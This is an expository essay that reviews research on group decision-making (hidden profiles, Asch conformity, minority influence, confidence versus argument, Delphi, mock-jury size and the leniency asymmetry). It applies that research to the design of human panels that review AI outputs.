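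Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared less information when they had more to gain from sharing it. Members shared more when they resembled one another (0.22) and when more of them could have reached the correct decision alone (0.52). A panel of a pharmacist, an engineer and an administrator has the varied knowledge it needs, but its members may share less information than three pharmacists would.

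### One informed member or two

In 25 of Stasser and Titus's groups, three members began with the same preference and the fourth disagreed. None of these groups chose the fourth member's candidate. All seven groups that chose A when the facts were divided included at least two members who had preferred A from the start. Among the groups whose facts favoured B, 24% chose A. A quarter of the members of those groups had initially preferred A, and at that rate about 26% of four-person groups would include two or more such members by chance. Discussion apparently did little to uncover A's advantages.

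A lone member can do much better when the answer can be proved. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished "intellective" tasks, which have an answer members can demonstrate to one another, from "judgemental" tasks, on which a group can only reach agreement. According to Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's summary of his conditions, a member can demonstrate an answer only if the group has enough information, the members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when they hear it, and the member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show it to them.

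In experiments by Laughlin and others, groups usually solved mathematical problems if one member had the correct answer, as the truth-wins model predicts. Vocabulary and general knowledge questions usually required two correct members, as in the truth-supported-wins model. People can follow a proof whoever offers it, but they can't work out the meaning of a rare word they don't know, so a second person who knows it helps convince them. On matters of judgement, groups generally followed the majority.

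A fact is also more likely to come up when two reviewers know it. If each has an even chance of mentioning it, the panel hears it 75% of the time instead of 50%, and whoever mentions it first has a colleague who can confirm it. Stasser and Titus's result, however, concerns two members with the same preference, and two people can prefer the same option without knowing the same facts. A second pharmacist would probably help the drug-dose panel, but two pharmacists who learned from the same outdated reference book might agree on the wrong dose.

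### Does AI review have demonstrable answers?

Some questions in AI review have answers that one reviewer can demonstrate to the others. A programmer can run a piece of code with an input that makes it fail, and anyone who can read the output will see the failure. A reviewer can demonstrate the correct drug dose only if the panel has a reliable reference book to consult. Whether a joke is too cruel to publish is a matter of judgement.

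Many reviews involve both kinds of question. The activity log can show whether the agent used a password it did not need, but not whether that is bad enough to justify shutting the agent down. If reviewers argue about the shutdown before anyone has opened the log, they end up arguing from opinion about a question the log could have settled. The bias towards shared information also seems worse on judgemental tasks. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch measured it by how strongly discussion time favoured shared facts, and found correlations of 0.86 on judgemental tasks and 0.62 on intellective ones, though the judgemental figure comes from only four studies.

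A group's beliefs about its task can also affect whether it reaches the right answer. In 1992 Stasser and Stewart gave groups a murder mystery with three suspects. *The Name-Letter-Effect in Groups* describes the clues as incriminating all three suspects but also clearing two of them, so a group that pools its clues can identify the culprit. Stasser and Stewart told some groups that the clues were enough to solve the case and others that they might not be. When members held different clues, the groups told that the clues were enough were more likely to identify the culprit.

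AI review probably resembles judgemental tasks more often than it needs to, because a panel that sees only the text cannot demonstrate most errors. Reference books, test environments and access to logs would make some answers demonstrable, giving a single informed member a better chance of convincing the others. They would help less with long research reports that have no clear test of success, or with disagreements about how much risk is acceptable.

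### What helps groups pool their facts

In Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), three-person groups also discussed a murder mystery, and each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of these unshared clues when everyone learned at the start which member was the expert on which suspect. Telling each member privately about their own expertise did not have this effect. After an announcement, listeners have a reason to take seriously a fact they can't confirm, and they know whom to ask.

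The chair of the drug-dose panel could open by saying that the pharmacist is there to check the dose, and then ask her about it. This takes almost no effort. But the announcements in the experiment were always accurate. A job title is less reliable, and members may also defer to colleagues because of their confidence or rank.

Real disagreement before discussion also helps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) studied 135 three-person groups that had to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at first succeeded more often, even if every member was wrong, and they did best when one member already favoured the right candidate. Disagreement helped mainly because it led to more intensive discussion.

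This seems to conflict with Stasser and Titus, who divided the facts to encourage disagreement and found that this did not help. But many of their members still leaned towards B, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues compared groups by the preferences that members actually held, in a much larger experiment. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that disagreement helps, though groups that disagreed still often failed.

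If no one on a panel disagrees, the panel can ask someone to argue the other side. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a "devil's advocate" made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the facts are more misleading, which is when a panel most needs a critic. The critic may argue well against approval without knowing about the password or the missing appointments.

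*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the research, reports that people asked to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. Many panels instead ask members for a private verdict before they talk, but Faulmüller and colleagues' results suggest that committing to an early verdict can make people resist facts they hear later. As a compromise, reviewers could write down what they noticed, read one another's notes, and then record separate verdicts before any discussion. The discussion would not influence those verdicts, though the other reviewers' notes could. Nobody appears to have tested this order on panels that review AI.

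The best arrangement may also depend on how well members know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect when everyone had all the clues. When members held different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did best. Strangers tended to add up opinions, while people who knew one another pooled information. A safety team that draws its reviewers from a large pool of contractors may therefore need a more structured discussion, in which each reviewer takes a turn reporting facts.

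Adding reviewers is less dependable. Tausczik and Huang gave a hidden-profile task to online discussion groups of 4 to 32 people. Larger groups tended to share more facts, but people in medium-sized groups performed best.

### An AI team member with the missing facts

If people fail to pool their facts, an AI system might do it for them. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team acted as an airline's selection committee choosing the best candidate for a pilot's job. Members had ten minutes to memorise their own information, and the team then had up to 30 minutes to decide. Members knew that each of them held some unique facts and that one candidate was best, and they earned a bonus if the team chose correctly. The AI team member was a chatbot based on ChatGPT, which the team could consult on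 a laptop.

Zercher and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- 25 teams had three people and no AI.
- 28 teams had three people and an AI that held all the facts the three people held between them.
- 28 teams had two people and an AI that held the facts a third person would have had.

Teams whose AI held all the facts made more accurate decisions than teams without AI, but teams whose AI held only one person's share did not. The researchers link this failure partly to mistrust and to the way these teams handled the AI's information. It may also be explained by their account of social validation. At least one person on the team could recognise each item the AI mentioned when it held every fact, but when it held a third person's share, nobody could confirm the facts that only it had, which put it in much the same position as the pharmacist.

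The successful teams don't necessarily show that AI makes people better at pooling information, because an AI with all the facts can recommend the best candidate and a team could succeed by following its advice. The AI's information was also accurate, so the experiment did not test what happens when a team trusts an AI that is wrong. Teams whose AI held one share of the information had two people instead of three, which makes the comparison less clear, although the researchers allowed for this in their analysis.

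An AI tool on a review panel could easily resemble the less successful kind of informed member. If it has processed an agent's entire activity log and the reviewers have read only a summary, its output can include facts that none of them can confirm from memory. The tool could cite the exact log entry for each fact, so that reviewers can look it up instead of deciding whether to trust the tool.

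## Laboratory studies of who persuades whom

A reviewer who opens an agent's log and finds the disputed entry has learned something. A reviewer who gives way because two colleagues are waiting for her to agree has learned nothing, although her recorded vote is the same. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two processes. Under informational influence, people take what others say as evidence. Under normative influence, they want to fit in. (Facts that nobody mentions, the problem in hidden profiles, can't influence anyone in either way.)

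Real discussions mix information with pressure, so experimenters have to separate the two. One method is to compare the answers people give aloud with those they give in secret. Deutsch and Gerard had some participants judge the lengths of lines from separate booths, where nobody could tell who had given which answer. These participants followed a wrong majority less often than people who sat face to face, but still did so sometimes, perhaps because they took several matching answers as evidence.

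Another method is to show participants one another's answers without the reasons behind them. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a reasoning problem whose correct answer strikes most people as wrong. The correct answer spread when participants could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. Experimenters can also set a new problem of the same kind afterwards, because someone who merely gave in will probably fail it.

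### One dissenter against a majority

In the 1950s Solomon Asch seated one real participant among six to eight people who secretly worked for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line, a task on which people judging alone almost never err. On certain trials, all of Asch's helpers gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials.

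Most answers were therefore correct despite the group. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists portray human nature, objects that accounts of the experiment usually understate this. About three-quarters of participants gave in at least once, but the rest never did.

Asch also varied the number of opponents. Participants erred on 3.6% of trials when they faced one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and larger majorities added little. Whether the majority was unanimous mattered far more than its size. According to *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, participants disagreed with the group two-thirds of the time when it was unanimous, and 95% of the time when the majority was above 80% but not unanimous. Errors fell to about 9% even when the dissenter, one of Asch's helpers, gave a worse answer than the majority's.

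The pharmacist on the drug-dose panel faces two opponents. On a panel of five with no other pharmacist, she would face four, which was enough for the full effect in Asch's experiment. She may find their disagreement easier to dismiss than Asch's participants did, because she knows her colleagues have no training in medicines, while his participants had no reason to think their eyesight was better than everyone else's. If the administrator also objects, even for a mistaken reason, the pharmacist may find it easier to speak up.

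Asch's result has held up well. Bond and Smith's analysis of 44 close replications found an average error rate of 25%. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, using five helpers, and found an error rate of 33%. They also asked for opinions on political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%. Group pressure probably affects harm ratings that depend on values at least as much as it affects answers to questions of fact. A replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, found more conformity when the majority belonged to the participant's own group, as colleagues on a safety team usually would.

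Paying people for correct answers should weaken normative influence, because giving in costs them money. In Franzen and Mader's experiment, payment cut errors from 33% to 25%. The earlier results they review are mixed. Baron and colleagues had 90 participants identify people they had seen, each alongside two helpers who gave the same wrong answer. Payment roughly halved conformity on easy questions, to 15%, but increased it on hard ones. The experiment was small, but the pattern makes sense if people who badly want to be right, and can't tell for themselves, treat the others' answers as their best evidence. Telling reviewers how much a decision matters could therefore make the engineer and the administrator rely more on each other when neither knows the dose.

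### Minorities that do not waver

In 1969, Serge Moscovici and colleagues reversed Asch's experiment by testing whether a minority could sway a majority. Groups of six, including two helpers instructed by the researchers, named the colour of plainly blue slides. When both helpers called every slide green, the four real participants said "green" 8.4% of the time. This fell to 1.25% when the helpers said "green" for only two-thirds of the slides, compared with 0.25% in groups without helpers.

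Participants then sorted ambiguous blue-green shades in private. Those who had heard the consistent minority tended to call more of the shades green, even if they had never said "green" in front of the group. This looks more like a change of judgement than a wish to fit in. Moscovici later claimed that a minority could change the colour people actually saw, and tested this with the afterimages that colours leave in the eye. In the 1990s Robin Martin repeatedly tried to replicate that work and found little support for it.

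Even the most consistent pair in the 1969 experiment changed fewer than one answer in ten, though they were wrong and gave no reasons. A pharmacist can expect similarly little from simply repeating "block", but she also has an argument to offer.

### Arguments against confidence

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 42 students three puzzles like this one: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, though many people say 10. After each answer, the student read a short argument that another student had made. The printed text had no tone of voice and no phrases such as "it's obvious", so readers could not use its author's confidence as a guide. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument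 for the right one. No student with the right answer switched in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

A larger online experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married, but most people say they can't tell. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one written argument, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer themselves. The more confident half switched about as often as the less confident half (42% and 36%). Readers were evidently following the logic and not just the wording, because when Trouche and colleagues altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, it persuaded only one of 26 people.

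Trouche and colleagues then had groups of three to five students discuss the same puzzle. Before discussion 22% of students had the right answer, and afterwards 63% did. All 11 groups in which at least one member started with the right answer adopted it, although in four of them someone else was the most confident. The researchers left out one group that rejected a correct member's answer because "married" and "not married" might not cover every case, such as widowers. That objection was reasonable, but including the group would make the count 11 out of 12.

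In other experiments, confidence played a larger role. Trouche and colleagues describe work by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when that partner was right, and seven of 12 still did when that partner was wrong. In an experiment by Aramovich and Larson, people who were alone in having the right answer but lacked confidence often kept it to themselves.

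Trouche and colleagues also found an exception when they tested 151 ten-year-olds. The children had to work out the profit of a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The answer is €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for more than the last sale price feels like a loss. In 13 groups, at least one child had the right answer, but only eight of those groups adopted it. Confident children with the wrong answer often won the argument. The researchers suggest that children who had calculated the profit correctly could not explain why €10 was wrong.

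The drug-dose panel may have the same difficulty. The pharmacist can state the right dose, but the engineer can still make the plausible reply that people take most tablets daily. If he speaks fluently and she can only repeat the dose, he may win the administrator over. She would probably do better to explain why this drug differs from most tablets.

### When confidence is a good guide

People who can't judge an argument may still learn something from a colleague's confidence. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested this with pairs who saw two brief displays and had to say which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person answered alone first, and pairs who disagreed then talked until they reached a joint answer.

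The researchers measured how sensitive each person was to differences in contrast, and did the same for the pair's joint answers. They compared the results with four models, each of which makes a different assumption about what partners can convey to each other. If the partners' sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the models predict the following for a pair at 10 and 8 and for a pair at 10 and 3:

| What settles a disagreement | Predicted sensitivity of the pair | 10 and 8 | 10 and 3 |
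|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| The partner with the better record | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Each partner's confidence on that trial | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| Everything each partner saw, and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 12.8 | 10.4 |

Only the confidence model fitted all the results. Fifteen pairs with similar eyesight did better together than the better partner did alone. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. When one partner's sensitivity was less than about 40% of the other's, most pairs did worse than the better partner. The formula gives the same limit, since (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is larger than s₁ only if s₂ is more than about 0.41 times s₁. Pairs who could share only their choices gained no advantage, even though they learned after each trial who had been right,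 whereas pairs who could talk gained one without that feedback.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains the loss in unequal pairs. "I'm fairly sure" reflects both how strong the signal looked and how reliable the speaker's eyes are. The listener can't separate the two, so the engineer's "fairly sure" about a drug dose sounds just like the pharmacist's.

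Pairs may benefit from using the more confident partner's answer even if they never talk. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people do a similar visual task alone, matched them into pairs afterwards, and took the more confident partner's answer each time. That answer was right 69.9% of the time, compared with an average of 67.8% for the better partner in each pair.

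Koriat then chose pairs of lines and shapes so that most people would misjudge some of them. On items that most people got right, following the more confident partner again beat following the better one (85.9% against 82.5%). On items that most people got wrong, following the more confident partner gave the right answer only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better partner and 31.9% for the less confident one. People's confidence matched how many others would give the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

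On these figures, following confidence gains 3.4 percentage points on ordinary items and loses 6.7 on misleading ones, so it stops helping once about a third of the items are misleading. Few AI outputs may be misleading in this way, but if automated filters settle the easy cases and pass the rest to people, a panel could see a much larger share of them. A polished answer with a plausible wrong dose, for example, is the kind of output most readers would misjudge. A confidence-weighted vote may work well in a trial on ordinary outputs and then fail on the cases that do the most damage. A safety team could check for this by recording reviewers' confidence on outputs with known faults, including some that fool most people.

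The team should collect those ratings before anyone talks. The review *Making better decisions in groups* reports that members of small groups start to express similar levels of confidence, which hides differences in ability.

### Giving unequal members equal weight

People may also fail to use what they know about one another's ability. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) tested pairs of men in Denmark, Iran and China on a visual task. It compared the weight participants gave a partner's opinion with the weight that would have made the pair most accurate. In all three countries, participants gave each other nearly equal weight, however much their abilities differed. This bias persisted when they were told how large the gap was and when they were paid for joint accuracy.

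*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating everyone as equal may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for a hard decision. How much accuracy a group loses this way depends on how much its members differ in ability. Three similar pharmacists would lose none by voting equally, but equal votes make the drug-dose panel less accurate than its pharmacist alone. The partners in these experiments had no qualifications to cite and could give no reasons beyond what they had seen. A pharmacist's job title might persuade colleagues more than a score on a screen does, although the experiments can't show that.

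### Rank and speaking time

Experiments on rank are older and fewer. In 1954 Paul Torrance gave several problems to bomber crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. One was a puzzle about buying and selling a horse, on which Trouche and colleagues later modelled their stamp problem. Crews accepted a correct answer from the pilot, who held the highest rank, more often than one from the gunner. The answer was the same in both cases, so rank explains the difference better than the quality of the solution does, although pilots may also have argued more forcefully.

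Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff (2009) found a similar advantage for dominant personalities in groups of students who had no formal ranks. Dominant members spoke up earlier and more often, and their groupmates rated them as more competent than their test scores justified. On mathematical problems, the groups nearly always settled on the first answer proposed. Other studies have found that people who talk more are more likely to emerge as leaders, but a person can emerge as a leader without changing the group's verdict. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) also lists the influence of dogmatic and dominant members as a known hazard of group decisions. The evidence is good enough to justify asking the most senior reviewer to speak last, which takes no extra time or money.

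### Writing down an opinion first

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people who wrote down their own judgement before hearing the others' were much less likely to follow a wrong majority. A private first vote could therefore help the pharmacist stick to her judgement, but it could also make the engineer less willing to correct his mistake.

*Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* gives a further reason for caution. Pairs did a visual search task, sometimes with each partner deciding privately first and sometimes negotiating an answer straight away. When the researchers secretly made one partner's display harder to see, pairs who had decided privately first gave too much weight to the less reliable partner's judgment. When pairs negotiated straight away, the more reliable partner took the lead and the joint decisions improved.

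This result may not carry over to a review panel. A person whose display is noisy can tell that he has seen very little, so he has good reason to defer if he has not yet committed to an answer. The engineer has no such warning, because the drug answer looks clear to him. The private vote still seems better for cases like his, especially if the form lets him write "I can't judge the dose" instead of making him choose.

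### The Delphi method

The Delphi method extends the private vote over several rounds. As Bolger and colleagues describe it, members give their judgements anonymously, and a facilitator sends back a summary, which may include the members' reasons and confidence. Members then revise their judgements, and this repeats until opinions stop changing. The facilitator usually averages the final answers with equal weights. Because the process is anonymous, members can't tell whether an argument came from the head of the department, and they can change their minds without backing down in public.

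*Improving deliberation*, by Collins, summarises a review by Rowe and Wright, which found that Delphi groups beat a simple combination of individual judgements in 12 of 14 studies. The benefit can be small, however. Collins also recounts an experiment in which Janet Sniezek asked groups of five students to forecast a campus shop's sales. Compared with the average of the members' first forecasts, Delphi cut the error by 2.3% and ordinary discussion cut it by 0.8%.

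Groups that chose their best forecaster and submitted that person's estimate cut the error by 7.5%. The groups recognised expertise fairly well, but the chosen forecasters moved towards their group's average after the discussion, which raised their error by 8.5%. Sniezek cautioned that she had tested small student groups on a single task.

Anonymity is a drawback when one member knows more than the others. An anonymous note that the dose is wrong may look like one opinion among three. The facilitator could label it "from a pharmacist" without giving a name, but on a panel of three everyone would know who wrote it. In a forecasting experiment, Bolger and colleagues found that the number of other opinions people saw affected how likely they were to change their minds but not how much their forecasts improved, so circulating more opinions does not replace circulating better reasons.

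### Assigned and genuine dissenters

A chair who asks someone to play devil's advocate ensures that the panel hears an objection, but the others know that the critic may not mean it. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a genuine dissenter with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. People who faced the genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions. The experiment measured how dissent affected people's thinking, and better thinking need not lead to a correct verdict. Collins considers the wider evidence on devil's advocates mixed and heavily dependent on context, with little research on working organisations.

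The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps most when members want the same outcome but disagree about something. A chair can't order people to disagree sincerely, but can use the disagreement that already exists. If a dozen reviewers each read an output alone, the chair could put together a panel that includes people who reached different verdicts. (Researchers have also had an AI play devil's advocate, in experiments on groups that receive AI advice.)

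### Several small groups instead of one

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, combined the decisions of several groups, whereas the procedures above all try to improve a single group. At a public event, 5,180 people wrote down estimates of eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the eight questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

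The main comparison used the 280 groups in which all five members had given valid answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates. But a single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first estimates, and the average of two groups' agreed answers was no more accurate than the average of their ten members' first estimates. Navajas and colleagues' result therefore strongly supports combining the answers of panels that have each held a discussion, but only weakly supports adding a discussion to a single panel.

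In the experiment, discussion reduced the error that people's first guesses shared and drew the members of each group together, but it pushed the groups further apart. Averaging the revised estimates of five people from five different groups therefore worked better than averaging five from the same group. For example, suppose that first guesses are on average 20 metres too low, a shared error that averaging thousands of them would not remove. If four groups are off by −15, +12, −10 and +5 metres after discussion, their average is only 2 metres too low.

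When people answered questions again without having discussed them in their groups, the error fell by less than 3%, so a second chance to answer does not explain the improvement. The groups' agreed answers were also more accurate than those given by seven simple rules, including a confidence-weighted average. In a follow-up, 100 people rated descriptions of what their groups had done. They gave the highest rating to "We shared arguments and reasoned together" and the second highest to following whoever had sounded most confident. These self-reports may be flattering, but they are consistent with the groups being more accurate than the simple rules.

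Carro and colleagues cite this experiment in support of the short group discussions they gave to people who judged debates between AI systems. The tasks differ in an important way, because nobody in the experiment was trying to persuade the audience of a wrong answer, such as a false height for the Eiffel Tower. A safety team with twenty reviewers could copy the procedure for harm ratings on a numerical scale by forming four panels of five and averaging the panels' ratings. That would take too much reviewer time for every output, but perhaps not for the few hundred examples that set the standard for everyone else. A decision to block or release an output gives no number to average, so the four panels would have to vote. Navajas and colleagues did not test whether the advantage holds with voting.

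## Mock juries: panel size, time pressure and severe judgements

Deciding whether to block or release an AI output is more like reaching a jury verdict than estimating a tower's height. Psychologists mostly study jury verdicts with mock juries, in which people read or watch a trial, discuss it and reach a verdict with no legal force.

### What mock juries offer and what they leave out

Researchers use mock juries because they can rarely observe real ones. In the 1950s a University of Chicago team recorded several juries in Wichita, Kansas, with the judges' permission. Congress responded by making it a crime to record a federal jury's deliberations. Researchers can show the same trial to fifty mock juries and change one feature, such as the number of jurors or the judge's instructions. Jurors also have to decide whether to punish someone, unlike participants in studies where groups estimate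 grades or choose a student president. This makes mock juries the best-studied example of small groups making severe judgements.

Mock juries leave out much of a real trial, however. Their verdicts send nobody to prison, and many participants are students who read a few pages of evidence and talk for less than an hour. Most of the cases also have no known answer, so researchers can count convictions but can't tell which ones were mistaken. If one kind of jury convicts more often, it may be convicting more guilty people, more innocent people, or both. Jurors also usually decide only one case, whereas a panel reviewing AI outputs may have to judge dozens in an afternoon.

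### Six jurors or twelve

Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, combined 17 studies that compared juries of six with juries of twelve. The studies covered 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer, and more often failed to reach a verdict. They may also have recalled the testimony more accurately, though Saks and Marti were less sure of this.

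That list of differences does not include verdicts. Jury size could still matter even if the conviction rate stayed the same, because juries can become less predictable without becoming harsher or milder on average. Twelve professors of law and psychology, including Saks, make this point in a brief to the US Supreme Court arguing for juries of twelve (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*). They quote an estimate that over two-thirds of twelve-person juries would award damages close to the average that the whole community would award, compared with half of six-person juries.

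These proportions match what averaging alone would produce. The spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people averaged, so awards by juries of six should vary about 1.41 times as much as awards by juries of twelve. If 68% of the larger juries' awards fall within a certain distance of the community's average, 52% of the smaller juries' awards will. This calculation assumes that a jury's award is the average of its members' opinions, but experiments on damages show that discussion can push awards well away from that average.

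Easy cases can hide any effect of jury size. In an experiment that Joan Kessler published in 1973, nearly 80% of jurors favoured the defendant before they talked. Fourteen of the 16 juries began with a majority on his side, and ten of those already had the five-sixths agreement required for a verdict, so juries of six and twelve had little room to differ. Angelo Valenti and Leslie Downing (1975) varied the strength of the evidence. Juries of six convicted more often than juries of twelve when the defendant seemed guilty, but size made no clear difference when he seemed innocent. A safety team that compared panel sizes on routine outputs could likewise conclude that three reviewers do as well as six, even if that isn't true for difficult outputs.

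Calabresi and colleagues report that members of six-person juries share speaking time more evenly, which could help a quiet pharmacist. Their other findings favour larger juries, which raise more issues and disagree more vigorously. All of this evidence compares juries of six and twelve, so we can infer little from it about the difference between panels of three and five.

### How the Supreme Court used the research

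In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed states to use six-person juries in criminal trials. The justices reasoned that six jurors were enough if they could do the job of twelve, and they referred to experiments that had found "no discernible difference" in results. Calabresi and colleagues checked the six sources the Court cited and found that none was an experiment that compared verdicts. One was a judge's impression of his own trials, another discussed how much money smaller juries might save, and a third only announced that a test would take place in New Jersey.

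The Court returned to the question eight years later in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), after a five-person jury in Atlanta convicted Claude Ballew, the manager of an adult cinema, of showing an obscene film. The justices ruled unanimously that five jurors were too few. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion reviewed the new research on jury size at length and concluded that it cast substantial doubt on panels smaller than six. But most of that research had found that six jurors did worse than twelve, so taken at face value it counted against the six-person jury, which Blackmun reaffirmed in the same opinion.

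*Jury Size and Verdict Consistency* points out that none of the research Blackmun cited compared juries of five and six, because nobody had done any. The closest thing he cited was a mathematical model by Stuart Nagel and Marian Neff. They treated convicting an innocent person as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and calculated that the best jury size was between six and eight. Their answer depended on guesses about how often jurors err and how many defendants are guilty. Justice Lewis Powell objected to Blackmun's "numerology" but agreed with the ruling, writing only that "a line has to be drawn somewhere".

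The US Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether criminal juries must have 12 members (*Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*, Associated Press, 2026). The case concerns Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor whom a six-person jury convicted of practising with a suspended licence. Florida and five other states use six-person juries in at least some criminal trials. Kian's lawyers rely mainly on what the word "jury" meant in 1791, so he could win without the justices settling what the experiments on jury size show.

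Anyone who sets the size of a review panel could repeat the Court's mistake. Experiments may show that a panel of twelve does better than a panel of six, but they can't identify a size below which panels suddenly become unsafe. A company that chooses three reviewers because three is affordable should give that as its reason, rather than cite research that tested other sizes.

### The chance that anyone disagrees

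The justices in *Williams* were wrong to think that a smaller jury would represent the community almost as well, because it is less likely to include someone with a minority view. If a share p of people hold some view, and a panel of n members is a random sample, the chance that nobody on the panel holds it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one member does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a view that 10% of people hold, this is 47% with six members and 72% with twelve.

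Having one such member may not be enough. In *Williams* the Court assumed that a juror who is outvoted five to one is in the same position as two jurors who are outvoted ten to two, because the proportions are equal. Asch's experiments had already shown otherwise, since people resisted a majority far better when somebody else broke ranks. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reached a similar conclusion in their 1966 study of American juries. Jurors who held out to the end, they found, seemed to need company at the start. The chance of having at least two members who share a view depends even more on size:

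| Panel size | At least one member, if 10% hold the view | At least two members, if 10% hold it | At least one member, if 25% hold it | At least two members, if 25% hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 58% | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 76% | 37% |
| 6 | 47% | 11% | 82% | 47% |
| 12 | 72% | 34% | 97% | 84% |

Increasing a panel from six to twelve people triples the chance that it includes at least two who share a view held by 10% of the population. When a panel of six includes anyone with that view, only one person holds it about three-quarters of the time, compared with just over half the time on a panel of twelve.

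Real juries show the same pattern, although they are not random samples because lawyers and judges remove some candidates. Calabresi and colleagues cite a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where 25% of the people called for jury service were Black. Only 2.1% of the twelve-person juries had no Black member, compared with 28.1% of the six-person juries. Random sampling would give about 3% and 18%, so the small juries were even less representative than expected. In a similar comparison of 133 California trials, described by the National Center for State Courts (2022), juries of eight were more than twice as likely as juries of twelve to have no Black member or only one.

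The same arithmetic applies to including people on a review panel who know a certain language, have used a certain drug or would notice a certain slur. A company would need 22 randomly chosen reviewers to have a 90% chance of including someone from a 10% minority, but if it knows which knowledge it needs, it can appoint two people who have it. Larger random panels are more useful for catching problems that nobody has anticipated.

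### Why evenly split juries tend to acquit

MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, combined earlier experiments and found that factions favouring acquittal won over divided juries more often than equally large factions favouring conviction, a pattern called the leniency asymmetry. To check whether it was peculiar to students, they compared students with members of the public in four-person juries that began with two votes on each side. The asymmetry was about equally strong in both groups.

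Their next experiment tested whether the standard of proof explained the asymmetry. Some mock jurors heard that they must be sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard in criminal trials. Others heard that guilt need only be more likely than not, the usual standard in civil cases. The asymmetry appeared only under the criminal standard, where a juror who wants to acquit needs to raise just one good doubt, while a juror who wants to convict has to answer every doubt.

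The asymmetry could arise even if nobody argued especially well. Suppose jurors convict only when they are at least 90% sure of guilt. Two jurors are 95% sure and want to convict, and two are 60% sure and want to acquit. If discussion brings all four to their average of 77.5%, they acquit. People who favour conviction can be at most 10 points above the threshold, but people who favour acquittal can be up to 90 points below it, so averaging their views usually leads to acquittal. If the threshold is 50%, both sides can be up to 50 points away from it, and neither has this advantage.

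The asymmetry matters most when opinion is closely divided. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) reports that, in laboratory research, a jury that starts with a majority of two-thirds or more usually adopts that majority's verdict, while other juries generally acquit or hang. Every divided panel of three starts with a two-thirds majority, so if three people behave as larger juries do, the drug-dose panel would follow the engineer and the administrator whichever standard of proof it used. The standard could decide the outcome on a panel of four or six that splits evenly.

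Evidence from real trials is less clear. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, discuss several studies of actual juries that found no leniency asymmetry, or even an advantage for jurors who favoured conviction. They identify a possible bias in how those studies coded their data. Their defence of the asymmetry deserves some caution because they published the original finding, but real juries are difficult to study. Researchers have to reconstruct the first votes from jurors' later memories, and strong evidence can produce both many first votes for conviction and a guilty verdict. Mock juries provide better evidence of cause and effect, but they can't show how large the effect is in a courtroom.

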